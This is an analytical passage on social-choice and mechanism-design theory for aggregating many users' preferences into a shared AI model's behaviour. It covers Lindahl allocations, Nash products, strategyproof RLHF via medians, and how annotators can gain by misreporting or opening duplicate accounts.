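Public goods are a closer model for an assistant, since all its users share its behaviour. The counterpart of a market equilibrium for public goods is a Lindahl allocation, in which each person pays her own price per unit of the shared good. The prices add up to the cost of a unit, and at these prices everyone wants the same quantity.

For example, Ann and Bob have 100 coins each, and an hour of street lighting costs one coin. Ann always wants to spend half her money on lighting, and Bob a quarter of his. If Ann pays two thirds of a coin per hour and Bob one third, she spends 50 coins and he spends 25, so both want 75 hours.

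Kıbrıs proves that every Lindahl allocation for the true utilities is an equilibrium outcome of the distortion game. In this case, Ann claims that each hour is worth two thirds of a coin to her, and Bob claims one third. The rule can't leave Bob worse off than his fallback, judged by the utility he reports, so he never pays more than a third of a coin per hour and Ann has to pay the rest. At that price she truly wants 75 hours, so no other report would help her. The same argument applies to Bob.

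Kıbrıs also proves the converse, that every equilibrium in linear reports leads to a Lindahl allocation, under a slightly wider definition that again limits each person's demand to what is feasible. The proof requires interiority, one private good that everyone has some of, and one shared good with a constant cost per unit.

Without interiority, people can end up with nothing. Suppose an hour of lighting costs one coin and Ann and Bob each value it at 0.8 coins, so it is worth 1.6 to them together. If both claim that lighting is almost worthless, the rule provides none. Neither can gain by admitting the truth, because whoever did would pay almost the whole coin for an hour worth 0.8 to them. Kıbrıs constructs a similar equilibrium, in which two people stay at the fallback although both could do better.

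Even the good equilibrium depends heavily on the tie-breaking proposals. According to their reports, Ann and Bob gain nothing from any amount of lighting, so the Nash product is zero for every amount. Software that only maximised the product would score 75 hours the same as none.

Users of an assistant also don't usually pay for its behaviour with a private good. In *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2020) study a model without a private good, where a group chooses a lottery over shared outcomes. Each person gets one unit of play money and faces her own price for each outcome. If nine users want A and one wants B, each of the nine would face a price of 10/9 for A and zero for B, while the tenth would face a price of 10 for B and zero for A. Each of the nine can then afford A with probability 9/10, and the tenth can afford B with probability 1/10, so all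 ten choose the Nash mix.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the outcome that maximizes the Nash product is always a Lindahl outcome, though not necessarily the only one. But they assume the utilities are known, so their result doesn't show that a group whose members all misreport would reach a Lindahl outcome.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a group can lose through mutual lying. In *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016) take the n-th root of the Nash product of n people's true utilities, and divide its best attainable value by its value in the worst equilibrium. They prove that this ratio is at most 2 for private divisible goods with additive utilities, so the group loses at most half of the best attainable value in equilibrium.

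The proof treats the division as a market in which everyone has the same budget. In any equilibrium, a participant could switch to reporting her true values for the goods she would get if everybody were honest, and zero for the others. This would raise prices by at most one budget in total, so those goods would cost at most their equilibrium price plus one budget. If that came to three budgets, she could afford a third of each good, and since nobody can gain by switching in an equilibrium, she must already have at least a third of the utility she would get if everybody were honest.

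The ratio of an agent's honest utility to her equilibrium utility is at most the cost of her honest bundle, measured in budgets. At equilibrium prices, the n honest bundles cost n budgets altogether, so the n ratios sum to at most 2n and average at most 2. The n-th root of their product can't exceed their average, so it is also at most 2.

The factor-of-2 bound limits the group's loss, but individuals can lose more than half their utility. In one of the paper's examples with many participants, about 37% of them keep only about 37% of the utility they would get if everyone reported honestly, while the rest lose almost nothing. The price of anarchy there is about 1.44. Because the measure is the n-th root of the product of utilities, a factor of 2 allows the product itself to fall by a factor of 1,024 for ten people.

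The bound depends on the kind of goods. If people need goods in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes, Brânzei and colleagues show that the price of anarchy equals the number of participants. Bei and colleagues point out that the proof of the factor-of-2 bound doesn't carry over to a resource such as land, where people have more ways to lie.

For behaviours that everyone shares, the loss can again grow with the number of participants. Suppose each of ten users has a favourite behaviour that nobody else wants, worth 1 to her, and all ten value a compromise C at 0.9. If everyone is honest, the assistant always shows C and each user gets 0.9. If only one user hides her liking for C, her utility rises to 0.91 and everyone else's falls to 0.81.

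If all ten users hide that they like C, the assistant shows each favourite a tenth of the time and everyone gets 0.1. This is an equilibrium, because the other nine favourites are each shown at least a tenth of the time whatever the last user reports. If two users both admitted to liking C, each would get 0.18, so the group could escape by coordinating. With n users and a compromise worth almost 1 to everybody, mutual lying divides everyone's utility by almost n. The loss can't be larger, since an honest user always gets at least 1/n of her maximum.

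### What liars would have to know

The reassuring equilibria require each participant's report to fit the others' closely. In the two-setting example, user 1 might claim a weight of 0.50 on S while user 2, hoping for a share of S, claims 0.55. The rule then gives S to user 2 and T to user 1, so each gets the setting they care about less. Their true utilities are 0.2 for user 1 and 0.4 for user 2, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 if both had reported honestly.

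Two experienced negotiators might avoid this mistake. Thousands of annotators usually can't see one another's answers and may rate each prompt only once, so they have little chance to adjust their reports until nobody wants to change. The theorems identify stable sets of reports but don't cover how people would reach them. The theorems also assume one identity per person, since a second account would bring a second budget.

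Even in a good equilibrium, the developer gets misleading data. When both users claim weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the outcome is the same as if they had been honest, but the developer can't tell from the reports that user 1 cares four times as much about S as about T. Ann's claim about street lighting shows the price she pays, but not how her enjoyment changes with the number of hours. A developer who used such reports to predict what people want from a new feature would probably get it wrong.

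### Large populations

Most annotators would have less reason to lie if each had little influence. Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, call a rule strategy-proof in the large if honesty is optimal for someone who takes the rule's "prices", or similar summary figures, as given. The definition applies in the limit of a very large population and, unlike ordinary strategyproofness, averages over the reports other people are likely to make.

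They prove that a rule has this property if it treats people with the same report alike and nobody envies what another person gets, as Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026) explain in *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment*. In a large enough population, one person's report doesn't change what people receive for each kind of report, so by lying she can only swap her own result for one she doesn't prefer. The theorem assumes a finite list of possible preferences that stays the same as the population grows, a condition that *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022) states.

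This is useful for private goods, where the Nash product gives an equal-income market allocation and everyone could afford anyone else's bundle. For a shared assistant, the envy condition holds trivially because everyone gets the same behaviour. One report will usually have almost no effect on the mix, so a person gains little from either lying or reporting honestly.

Even in a large electorate, one voter can sometimes gain a lot by misreporting. In a 211-voter version of the five-voter example from Aziz and colleagues, 101 voters like only x, 100 like all of y₁ to y₁₀, and the other ten each like x and a different one of the y behaviours. If the voter who likes x and y₁ reports only y₁, her utility rises from 0.57 to 1, because her ballot determines which of the ten y behaviours gets almost half the probability.

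She has this much influence because nobody else casts the same ballot. With ten copies of every voter (2,110 voters in total), the same lie by one person raises her utility only to 0.71, and with a hundred copies, only to 0.60. The gain from lying therefore shrinks as the population grows if there are many people of each kind, but it may not shrink if newcomers bring new preferences.

Echenique and colleagues prove a guarantee for particular sets of reports that are close to a population whose preferences the designer specified in advance. The guarantee doesn't cover the Nash product, because their rule assigns private bundles by maximising a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights. On the overall loss, Brânzei and colleagues cite Cole and Tao's result that the price of anarchy, measured by the sum of utilities, approaches 1 in large markets with some randomness.

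These results assume that people act separately. An organised campaign that controls 5% of the accounts keeps its influence however large the population becomes. Individuals can also keep their influence in a large population if few others care about the same question. If an assistant has 20,000 annotators but only twelve care how it answers in Icelandic, each of the twelve has roughly as much influence over those answers as they would in a group of twelve.

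## Rules altered to reward honest reports, and what they cost

A developer who can't rely on a large population to keep people honest can change the rule so that people don't gain by lying. No rule is efficient, fair to everyone and strategyproof at once, so any such change sacrifices some efficiency or fairness. The best-known change gives people only part of what they would otherwise have received.

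### Charging people for the harm they cause

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, keep the Nash product but take back some of what it hands out. Their Partial Allocation mechanism is for private goods that people can split. It first finds the division that maximises the product of the reported utilities. For each person i, it then finds the division that would maximise the product for the others if she were absent. Finally, it gives her only a fraction fᵢ of everything in her original bundle and throws the rest away, where

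fᵢ = (product of the others' utilities with her present) / (product of the others' utilities with her absent).

The others can't do worse without her, so fᵢ is at most 1. If her presence costs them nothing, she keeps her whole bundle.

The earlier example with three goods shows how this works. Person 1 values the goods at 2, 1 and 0, and person 2 values them at 0, 1 and 1. With honest reports, the Nash product gives the first good to person 1 and the other two to person 2, so each has a utility of 2. Person 2 would also have a utility of 2 if person 1 were absent, so person 1's fraction is 2/2 and she keeps all of the first good. Person 1 would have a utility of 3 if person 2 were absent, so person 2's fraction is 2/3. Person 2's utility therefore falls from 2 to 1.33, and a third of each of her goods goes to waste.

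Under the plain Nash product, person 1 could get almost 3 by pretending that the first good was nearly worthless to her. The same lie now gets her only about 1.5, less than the 2 she gets by being honest. It leaves person 2 with only the third good, worth 1 instead of 2, so person 1 keeps only about half of her bundle.

No other lie helps person i either. The denominator of fᵢ doesn't depend on her report, because it is calculated from a division made without her. Her final utility is fᵢ times the true value of her bundle, so it equals her true utility times the others' reported utilities, divided by a number she can't influence. The numerator is the Nash product calculated with her true utilities, which the rule maximises if she reports honestly. The argument works only if half a bundle is worth half as much as the whole, which is true if people add up the values of goods or need them in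 fixed proportions.

In auctions with money, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule charges each bidder the loss her presence causes the others. Cole and colleagues describe the discarded goods as a payment of this kind, with the loss measured in logarithms of utility.

The proof that no liar can more than double her utility also shows that one person who joins reduces the product of the others' utilities by less than a factor of e. Under this rule, everyone therefore keeps more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the utility she would get under the Nash product. The loss is greatest when everybody wants the same single good. With two people, the Nash product gives each of them half. Each person's presence halves the other's utility, so each keeps only half of her share, or a quarter of the good, and half of the good is wasted. With ten people, each keeps 0.9⁹, or 39%, of her tenth.

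Other strategyproof rules can't improve much on this guarantee. Suppose each of n people has a favourite item worth F to her and at most 1 to anyone else, where F is large. There are also F small items worth 1 each to everyone. The Nash product gives each person her favourite and an equal share of the small items, worth F + F/n in total. If one person claims to value every item at 1, she gets all the small items as well as her favourite.

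A rule that guarantees everyone a fraction r of her Nash utility must then give the liar about a fraction r of the small items and, in the worst case, of her favourite too, so her true utility is about 2rF. Each of the n people must get at least this much by reporting honestly, but no rule can give all of them more than F + F/n. So r is at most about (n + 1)/(2n), which is 3/4 for two people and approaches 1/2 as n grows.

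The guarantee is much better when many people compete for each item. Cole and colleagues model this case on the Czechoslovak privatisation of the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. Their second rule gives everyone one unit of play money and raises the prices of items in excess demand until it can assign each person to one item that offers her the best value. An item priced at 10.5 goes to at most ten people, who each get 1/10.5 of it, and the rule discards the rest. If every item's price in the Nash solution is at least k, honesty is optimal and everyone keeps at least k/(k + 1) of her Nash utility.

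### Why this doesn't carry over to a shared assistant

With private goods, the rule can throw away half of one person's bundle without affecting anyone else's. An assistant's users don't have separate bundles, so if the assistant stops showing a behaviour in some cases, everyone who likes that behaviour loses, including people who should have kept their full share.

When nine of the ten users want A and one wants B, the formula gives the dissenter a fraction of 0.9⁹, or 0.39, and each of the others 0.994. The developer could do this by replacing most of B's cases with a refusal, because only one person wants B. But if all ten liked a compromise C, each refusal in place of C would take one case from every user, regardless of the fraction each was supposed to keep.

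The closest substitute is to ration access. The assistant would use the same Nash mix for everyone but answer only a fraction fᵢ of user i's requests. If users care only about the answers they receive themselves, the proof of honesty and the 1/e guarantee still hold.

I doubt many developers would want this. Nine users would keep 99.4% of their access, while the dissenter would lose 61% of hers, cutting her utility from 0.1 to 0.039. She loses most because her presence changes the outcome most, yet protecting people like her was the reason for choosing the Nash product. Rationing also wouldn't deter a company that wants the assistant to recommend its products to others, or an annotator who never uses it.

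Annotators usually work for pay, so a developer could charge them money instead. Several research groups have designed such payments for RLHF, but *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes financial incentives as often impractical.

### Charging less than the full amount

A developer can also accept some lying in exchange for less waste. Bei and colleagues do this for private goods by raising each person's fraction to a power c between 0 and 1. The rule is the plain Nash product at c = 0, where nobody loses anything, and Partial Allocation at c = 1. In between, the incentive ratio is at most 2^(1−c), and everyone keeps at least e^(−c) of her Nash utility.

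The first bound follows from writing the liar's final utility as a constant times two factors. The first is the Nash product, calculated with her true utilities and raised to the power c. The second is her utility before the discount, raised to the power 1 − c. A lie can't increase the first factor, because honesty already maximises it. A lie can at most double her utility before the discount, so it multiplies her final utility by at most 2^(1−c).

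The last column of the table gives the most that any deterministic rule could guarantee at the same incentive ratio. Bei and colleagues prove that this maximum is 2^(−c).

| c | Incentive ratio at most | Share of Nash utility everyone keeps | Most that any rule without randomness can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1.68 | 78% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 61% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 47% | 59% |
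| 1 | 1 | 37% | 50% |

In the example with three goods, setting c to 0.5 raises person 2's utility from 1.33 to 1.63. But person 1 then benefits from lying again, since her lie gives her a utility of about 3 × √0.5, or 2.12, though this is only 6% more than she gets by reporting honestly. Lying stops benefiting her once c exceeds about 0.585.

When people divide land, even the full charge doesn't always make honesty optimal. If the rule always discards land from the left, someone who wants only the right-hand part of a plot can claim to want all of it and lose only land she didn't want. Bei and colleagues show that such lies can raise a person's utility by a factor approaching 1.44, and that no lie can raise it by more than a factor of e. Discarding a randomly chosen part makes honesty optimal on average. A developer who rationed access to an assistant would also need to choose refusals at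 random, since users might otherwise arrange for them to fall on requests they don't care about.

Bei and colleagues also give a rule for dividing land between two people that discards none of it and has an incentive ratio of 4/3, compared with at least 3/2 for the Nash product. Each person marks the point that splits the land into halves of equal value to her. The person whose mark is further left gets everything to the left of both marks, and the other gets everything to the right. The rule then divides the strip between the marks so that each person gets at least half of the strip's value by her own report. Neither envies the other, but one may receive land that only the other wants, so the rule isn't efficient.

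### Mixing in a rule that liars can't influence

Another repair, which works directly on a shared mix, has the developer use the Nash mix with probability λ and otherwise pick one of the listed behaviours uniformly at random. A lie can't change what the random pick is worth to the liar, so including it reduces her gain from lying. For any given number of behaviours, the developer can bring the incentive ratio arbitrarily close to 1 by lowering λ.

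Using the lottery often enough to make lying much less rewarding greatly lowers other voters' utility, as the earlier example of 211 voters and 11 behaviours shows. One voter who liked two of the behaviours could raise her utility from 0.57 to 1 by lying, a factor of 1.75. The lottery is worth 2/11, or 0.18, to her. If the developer uses it half the time, lying still multiplies her utility by 1.57. To reduce the factor to 1.2, the developer has to use the lottery about 90% of the time. Each of the 101 voters who like only x then gets a utility of 0.13 instead of 0.52, which removes most of the benefit of using the Nash product.

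The lottery helps less as the list of behaviours grows. If the developer added 89 behaviours that nobody likes, the lottery would be worth only 0.02 to the liar, and reducing the factor to 1.2 would leave the Nash mix with about 1% of the probability.

The conditional utilitarian rule is a better one to mix with the Nash product, because it is strategyproof but still responds to voters' preferences. In the same electorate, it gives the voter a utility of about 0.57 whether or not she lies. Using each rule half the time reduces her gain from lying to a factor of 1.38 and hardly lowers honest voters' utility.

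In the five-voter example from the impossibility proof, the first voter even does worse by lying under this rule. If the developer uses the Nash mix 40% of the time and the conditional utilitarian rule otherwise, she gets 0.888 by reporting honestly and 0.880 by lying. These are only two lies in two electorates, though, and the combined rule is still inefficient for some ballots.

### Strategyproof training with medians

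*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* drops the Nash product and instead aims to maximize the average utility of k annotators. Like Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, it treats an annotator's utility as a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as warmth or length. An annotator can lie by answering comparisons as if her weights were different.

An annotator can gain from such a lie when the method maximises the sum of reported utilities. In a small example, annotator 1 cares only about the first feature and annotator 2 only about the second. Answer a scores 1/2 on both features, while answer b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. With honest reports, a's total is 1 and b's is 3/4, so a wins. If annotator 1 claims to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, a's total drops to 1/2 and b wins. Her true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and annotator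 2's falls from 1/2 to 0.

In the worst case described earlier, one liar destroys nearly all of the average utility but gains almost nothing.

In the worst case, strategyproof methods reach only 1/k of the attainable average. The proof treats a training problem with one prompt as an election between answers. If a unanimous favourite is not required to win, Gibbard's theorem implies that the only strategyproof methods are lotteries between rules that follow a single voter and rules that choose between two fixed options.

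Both kinds of rule do badly when each person has a different favourite and everyone values a compromise almost as much, as in the earlier example of mutual lying. Following a single annotator yields about 1/k on average, whereas the compromise yields almost 1. A rule limited to two fixed options will rarely include the compromise when there are enough possible answers.

To avoid this result, the paper restricts the problem. It assumes that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently, anywhere within a range. Under this assumption, its method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, nearly removes the incentive to lie. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's recorded choices most probable. The method has five steps:

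1. Estimate each annotator's weights from her comparisons.
2. Surround each estimate with a region that very probably contains the weights she answered by. More comparisons make the region smaller.
3. Pick one point from each annotator's region and take the median weight for every feature separately. Repeat this for all possible picks, which gives a set of medians.
4. Score each candidate policy by its utility under the least favourable median in the set.
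5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Using the median of the reported weights makes exaggeration useless. Suppose three annotators give warmth weights of 5, 1 and −2. The median is 1, so the assistant becomes as warm as the range allows. If the third annotator claims −200 instead, the median is still 1, whereas the average would fall from 1.33 to about −65. She could change the median only by pretending to like warmth, which would raise it. Lying about length wouldn't help her on warmth either, because the developer can set each feature separately.

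If the weights were known perfectly, honesty would be exactly optimal. Estimation errors can push a median to the wrong side of zero, so a small incentive to lie remains. The upper bound on the gain from lying is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The bound also depends on how well the comparisons cover everything the assistant might do, since a lie could lead to almost any policy. The developer controls this coverage, because it depends on the questions and not on the answers.

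Annotators may still exaggerate how much they like or dislike a feature. The paper proves that this doesn't weaken its guarantee for the average, since exaggeration only makes it less likely that an error will reverse the sign. But the developer can't learn the true strength of people's preferences from such reports, as with the mutual lying in bargaining.

The restriction is severe because many features of an answer conflict, as when a user wants it to be both short and complete. The example with answers a and b depends on such a conflict, so the assumption excludes it. Users' utilities must also be linear in features the developer already knows.

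One of the two error terms in the guarantee for the average shrinks as the number of annotators grows, because the median of their weights is supposed to approach the average. This happens if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2, the median is 1 and the average is −0.2, however many annotators take part. The method would then maximise a feature that lowers average utility.

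The other term grows in proportion to the number of annotators and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each makes. To keep it constant, a developer who doubles the number of annotators needs about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how large these errors would be for a real assistant.

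Even with perfect data, the method doesn't protect minorities. If nine users want A and one wants B, the median report is A, so the assistant always shows A. The user who wants B has no reason to lie, because nothing she reports can change the result, but she loses the one-tenth share that the Nash product would have given B.

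## Duplicate identities as hidden weights

The discounts, lotteries and medians of the last section assume that each person reports once. Someone who opens extra accounts can gain under the Nash product without lying about what she likes. If participant 1 takes part k times with the same report, her gain enters the product k times, and the rule maximises

(u₁ − d₁)ᵏ × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

This is a weighted Nash product in which she has weight k and everyone else has weight 1. A developer might choose unequal weights on purpose, but here nobody chose them, and the software still treats every account alike. Computer scientists call an extra account of this kind a Sybil.

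### Copies as bargaining power

Nash derived his rule for two people from four conditions. The outcome must be efficient, it must not depend on the scale or zero point of anyone's utilities, and removing unchosen options must not change it. The fourth condition, symmetry, requires equal gains for two people whose positions are interchangeable.

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, identified the rules that remain when symmetry is dropped. These are the asymmetric Nash solutions, which maximise (u₁ − d₁)ᵃ × (u₂ − d₂)ᵇ for fixed weights a and b. Anbarci and Sun credit John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with proposing them in 1972. Kalai then showed that they are exactly the solutions that arise from the symmetric rule when each player is replicated.

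If three people with identical interests bargain against two others with identical interests, the symmetric product for all five is (u₁ − d₁)³ × (u₂ − d₂)², which gives the two groups weights of 3 and 2. Conversely, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 pick the same outcome as groups of three and two, because multiplying both exponents by 5 doesn't change which option wins. Groups of the right sizes can also approximate any other ratio of weights as closely as desired.

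The symmetric Nash product gives equal weight to each account rather than to each person, so a participant who can open enough accounts can turn it into almost any asymmetric version that favours her.

### Ten users, one of them with k accounts

Suppose nine users want only A and a tenth wants only B. If the tenth has k accounts, the rule maximises p⁹(1 − p)ᵏ, where p is A's share. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives 9/p = k/(1 − p), so B's share is k/(9 + k).

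The table compares this with other generalised averages, where the sum has an exponent of 1 and the Nash product an exponent of 0.

| Accounts of the B supporter | Sum | Exponent 1/2 | Nash product | Exponent −1 | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 9 | tie | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
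| 18 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Under the sum, extra accounts don't change the outcome until the B supporter has nine, when A and B tie. With a tenth, B gets the whole share. Under the worst-off rule, exact copies have no effect, because repeating a value doesn't change the minimum. For rules between these two, with exponent r, B's odds with k accounts are (k/9) to the power 1/(1 − r). Doubling the number of accounts therefore multiplies B's odds by 4 at r = 1/2, by 2 under the Nash product and by about 1.4 at r = −1.

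Under the Nash product, the dissenter's second account raises B's share by 0.08 and her tenth raises it by 0.03, so the returns diminish but never reach zero. The utility of A's supporters falls from 0.9 to 0.82 when she opens a second account, and to 0.5 when she has nine.

A developer gets no warning from the outcome, because it doesn't change suddenly at any threshold. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 want B, and 100 of those open three extra accounts each. B's share rises from 10% to 12.6%, exactly as it would if 300 new users who want B had joined. Under the sum, the same 300 accounts would not change the outcome.

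The sum does worse in this comparison when opinion is closely divided. If 5,100 users want A and 4,900 want B, 201 fake accounts move B from 0% to 100% under the sum. Under the Nash product, they move B from 49% to just over 50%. A small campaign therefore shifts the outcome slightly in any dispute under the Nash product, while under the sum it changes nothing in most disputes and reverses the outcome in a few.

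The outcome changes smoothly with the number of identities only if the developer can mix behaviours. Suppose instead that the developer must choose one behaviour for everyone. The nine value A at 1 and B at 0.5, and the tenth, who has k identities, has the opposite values. The product is then 0.5ᵏ for A and 0.5⁹ for B, so the rule switches from A to B when k passes 9. Maximising the sum would give the same switching point.

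Supporters of A can open extra accounts too. If everybody has the same number of accounts, the whole product is raised to a power and the mix doesn't change. But anyone who keeps to one account loses influence relative to those who open more. If the nine supporters of A each open a second account and the dissenter doesn't, B's share drops from 10% to 1/19, or about 5%.

### Gains that need no knowledge of the others

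Unlike a free-rider, the owner of duplicate accounts doesn't have to guess correctly which behaviours will do well without her support, at least with approval ballots. This follows from a theorem that Brandl and colleagues proved for a different purpose.

In one model, donors pay into a common fund and approve some of the projects it could support. The rule maximises the product of the donors' utilities, each raised to the power of that donor's contribution. By a theorem about this rule, if a donor adds an amount to the fund, total spending on the projects she approves grows by at least that amount. It can grow by more, because the rule may also redirect other people's money towards those projects. The theorem is meant to reassure donors that contributing is worthwhile.

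To apply it to accounts, treat each one as a contribution of one coin. With n people and one account each, the fund holds n coins, and a participant with utility u has nu coins spent on behaviours she likes. If she opens k − 1 further accounts with the same ballot, the fund holds n + k − 1 coins, and spending on what she likes is at least nu + k − 1. Her utility is therefore at least

(nu + k − 1)/(n + k − 1),

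which is larger than u unless u is already 1. In the ten-user example, this minimum is k/(9 + k), exactly what the dissenter gets. A donor, however, pays for her additional weight, while an account adds nothing to what the assistant can offer.

The gain is often larger than the guaranteed minimum. In the five-voter free-riding example, the voter who likes only y₁ and y₂ has a utility of 0.26 with one account. By the theorem, a second account raises her utility to at least 0.38, and in this example it rises to 0.42.

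In the variant where the two voters who liked only x like only z instead, the first voter lowered her utility from 0.4 to 0.3 by hiding that she likes x. If she instead adds a second account with her honest ballot, her utility rises to 0.67.

Brandl and colleagues criticise summing utilities because one additional vote is unlikely to change which project is most popular, so people who dislike that project have little reason to take part. Under the Nash product, every voter whose utility is below 1 has a reason to vote, and the same reason to vote twice. Ballots alone don't show whether a new account belongs to a new participant, so a developer who relies only on them can't keep the incentive to participate while removing the incentive to vote twice.

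When people report intensities, adding an exact copy of an account never lowers its owner's utility, but doesn't always raise it. In the example with the settings S and T, user 1 gets all of S and none of T with one to four honest accounts, for a utility of 0.80. A fifth account gets her part of T and raises her utility to 0.83.

### The most that k accounts can yield

The limit of 2 for liars rests on a lemma from Aziz and colleagues: when k people join, the product of the others' utilities falls by at most a factor of eᵏ. They don't apply this to fake accounts, but the argument doesn't depend on the k reports coming from different people, so a limit for duplicates follows as a short corollary.

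Let p be the mix when all n people report honestly under one identity each, and let q be the mix when one of them controls k accounts and submits any reports she likes. For each of the others, the relevant ratio is that person's true utility under q divided by their true utility under p.

1. The k accounts reduce the others' product by at most a factor of eᵏ compared with the mix chosen without the owner, and that mix is at least as good for the others' product as p. The n − 1 ratios therefore have a product of at least e⁻ᵏ.
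2. An average of positive numbers is at least as large as their geometric mean. The ratios therefore add up to at least (n − 1)e^(−k/(n−1)).
3. Because p is the Nash mix for the true utilities, the ratios of all n people, including the owner, add up to at most n.

Subtracting the second result from the third shows that k accounts multiply the owner's utility by at most

n − (n − 1)e^(−k/(n−1)).

This limit is always below k + 1, because e⁻ˣ > 1 − x for any positive x. For ten people, it is about 2.8 with two accounts and 6.7 with nine. As in the original theorem, utilities must be concave and never negative, which excludes invented fallbacks.

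Exact copies come close to the limit in large populations. If one of n users wants B and everyone else wants A, k honest copies multiply her utility by nk/(n + k − 1), which approaches k as n grows. With nine accounts, the factor is 5 among ten users and 8.9 among 1,000. In a population of 1,000, fifty accounts multiply her utility by almost 48, but B's share is still only 4.8%.

She can gain slightly more by combining copies with a lie. Keeping the exact power in the first step, instead of rounding up to e, lowers the limit to (nk + n − 1)/(n + k − 1). Suppose the dissenter among ten users has a true value of 0.1 for A. With one honest account, she sees only A and gets 0.1. With four accounts that all report 0 for A, B's share is 4/13 and her true utility is about 0.38. That is 3.77 times as much, which matches the new limit exactly. The same lie reaches the limit for every k, so the formula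 cannot be improved in general.

The limit of 2 for coalitions does not prevent such gains, even though k accounts with one owner resemble a coalition. The theorem compares the outcomes of honest and false reports from the same set of voters, and fake accounts enlarge that set. If the dissenter has four accounts, the theorem's baseline is the outcome in which all four report honestly, where B already has 4/13. The theorem limits only what the accounts could gain beyond that baseline by lying.

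The others' ratios can fall by about s in total when s existing participants misreport together, and by about k when one person has k accounts. The s participants who misreport divide what the others lose, whereas the person with k accounts can receive all of it.

Strategyproof rules can reward duplicates too, because strategyproofness also takes the set of participants as given. In the ten-user example, random dictatorship picks one of the dissenter's k accounts with probability k/(9 + k), the same share as under the Nash product. Under the Partial Allocation mechanism, two people who want the same divisible good each receive a quarter of it. If one of them opens a second account, each of the three accounts receives 4/27. Her total rises to about 0.30, and the other person's falls to about 0.15.

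### Why rescaling doesn't help

Scale invariance does not remove the extra weight an owner gains from duplicate accounts. If the owner's k accounts all multiply their reports by c, their contribution to the product changes from uᵏ to cᵏuᵏ. The constant cᵏ drops out of the comparison between mixes, but the exponent k remains. Range normalisation has the same limitation, since it gives every fake account the same standing as a real user.

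Accepting only concave reports doesn't help either. In the example with a fixed dial, that requirement stopped user 1 from claiming a utility of p², but user 1 can move the dial just as far with two accounts that each report the true utility p, which is concave. Duplicate accounts also break the guarantee that each of two people receives at least half of their maximum, since user 2 can be left with only 1/(k + 1) of theirs if user 1 has k accounts.

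The Nash product requires a separate report for each annotator, so an annotator can gain weight by splitting her comparisons between two accounts, which wouldn't work in ordinary RLHF. Suppose each of the ten users makes 20 comparisons, and the dissenter makes ten of hers under a second name. Ordinary RLHF pools all 200 comparisons, so the training data stay the same. A developer who fits utilities for each account now has eleven reports instead of ten. If ten comparisons are enough to show that she prefers B, B's share rises from 0.10 to 0.18 without any extra work from her. Under the Nash product, making more comparisons from one account only makes the estimate of her utilities more precise.

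### Accounts that disagree with each other

A user can gain more from accounts with different reports than from honest copies. In the example with settings S and T, a second honest account left user 1's utility at 0.80. If the second account instead reports weights of 0.2 on S and 0.8 on T, the rule gives her all of S and about 42% of T. Her true utility rises to 0.88, and user 2's falls from 0.60 to 0.35. The honest account keeps S from going to user 2, and the second account appears to gain little from S, so the rule also gives her part of T.

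Two accounts that both claim a weight of 0.41 on S would bring her slightly more, about 0.89, but she would have to know user 2's weights almost exactly. If he really puts 0.45 on S instead of 0.40, she loses most of S with the two identical reports and gets only 0.35. The pair with different reports still gives her 0.80, the same as honesty would. A participant with several accounts can thus use some of them to insure against a lie that goes wrong, which someone with one account can't do.

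### Extra connections on a shared line

The internet offers a real parallel, because computers that send data over the same line have to divide its capacity. Most use TCP, a set of rules that slows each connection down when the line is congested. Briscoe recounts in *Flow Rate Fairness* that Ravi Mazumdar and co-authors proposed in 1991 to base the division on Nash's bargaining solution. The result is known as proportional fairness, and on a single line it amounts to maximising the product of the connections' speeds.

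If ten users have one connection each, everybody gets a tenth of the line. A user who opens k connections gets k/(9 + k) of it, the same formula as for the dissenter. *Applications with multiple parallel flows* (Medhi, 2014) shows that proportional fairness applies to several versions of TCP and calculates how much an application gains by opening parallel connections. In the paper's model of a chain of network nodes, an application gains whether it links the two ends of the chain or only neighbouring nodes.

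Briscoe describes how file-sharing programs exploited this by running more connections for longer. Some internet providers responded by capping data volume or slowing particular programs, and other users of the same lines suffered. Briscoe also notes that groups can multiply their connections without inventing new members. If three pairs of computers relay parts of each other's data, their three connections appear as nine on the line they share.

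The parallel is imperfect because each connection gets its own share of capacity, whereas all accounts on an assistant experience the same behaviour. Under the worst-off rule, exact copies of a user therefore don't change the outcome, but extra connections do. The rule gives every connection on a line an equal share, so a user can also gain capacity under it by splitting traffic across more connections. Briscoe's example of cheating uses this rule.

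Network engineers found that users no longer gain by splitting a connection when they have to pay for weight. *Differentiated End-to-End Internet Services using a Weighted Proportional Fair Sharing TCP* explains that one connection at a price of two then gets the same speed as two connections at a price of one each. This is Kalai's replication in another form, except that the owner has paid for both copies. Briscoe favours charging or limiting users according to the congestion they cause, however many connections they use, and argues that fairness only makes sense between real people and organisations.

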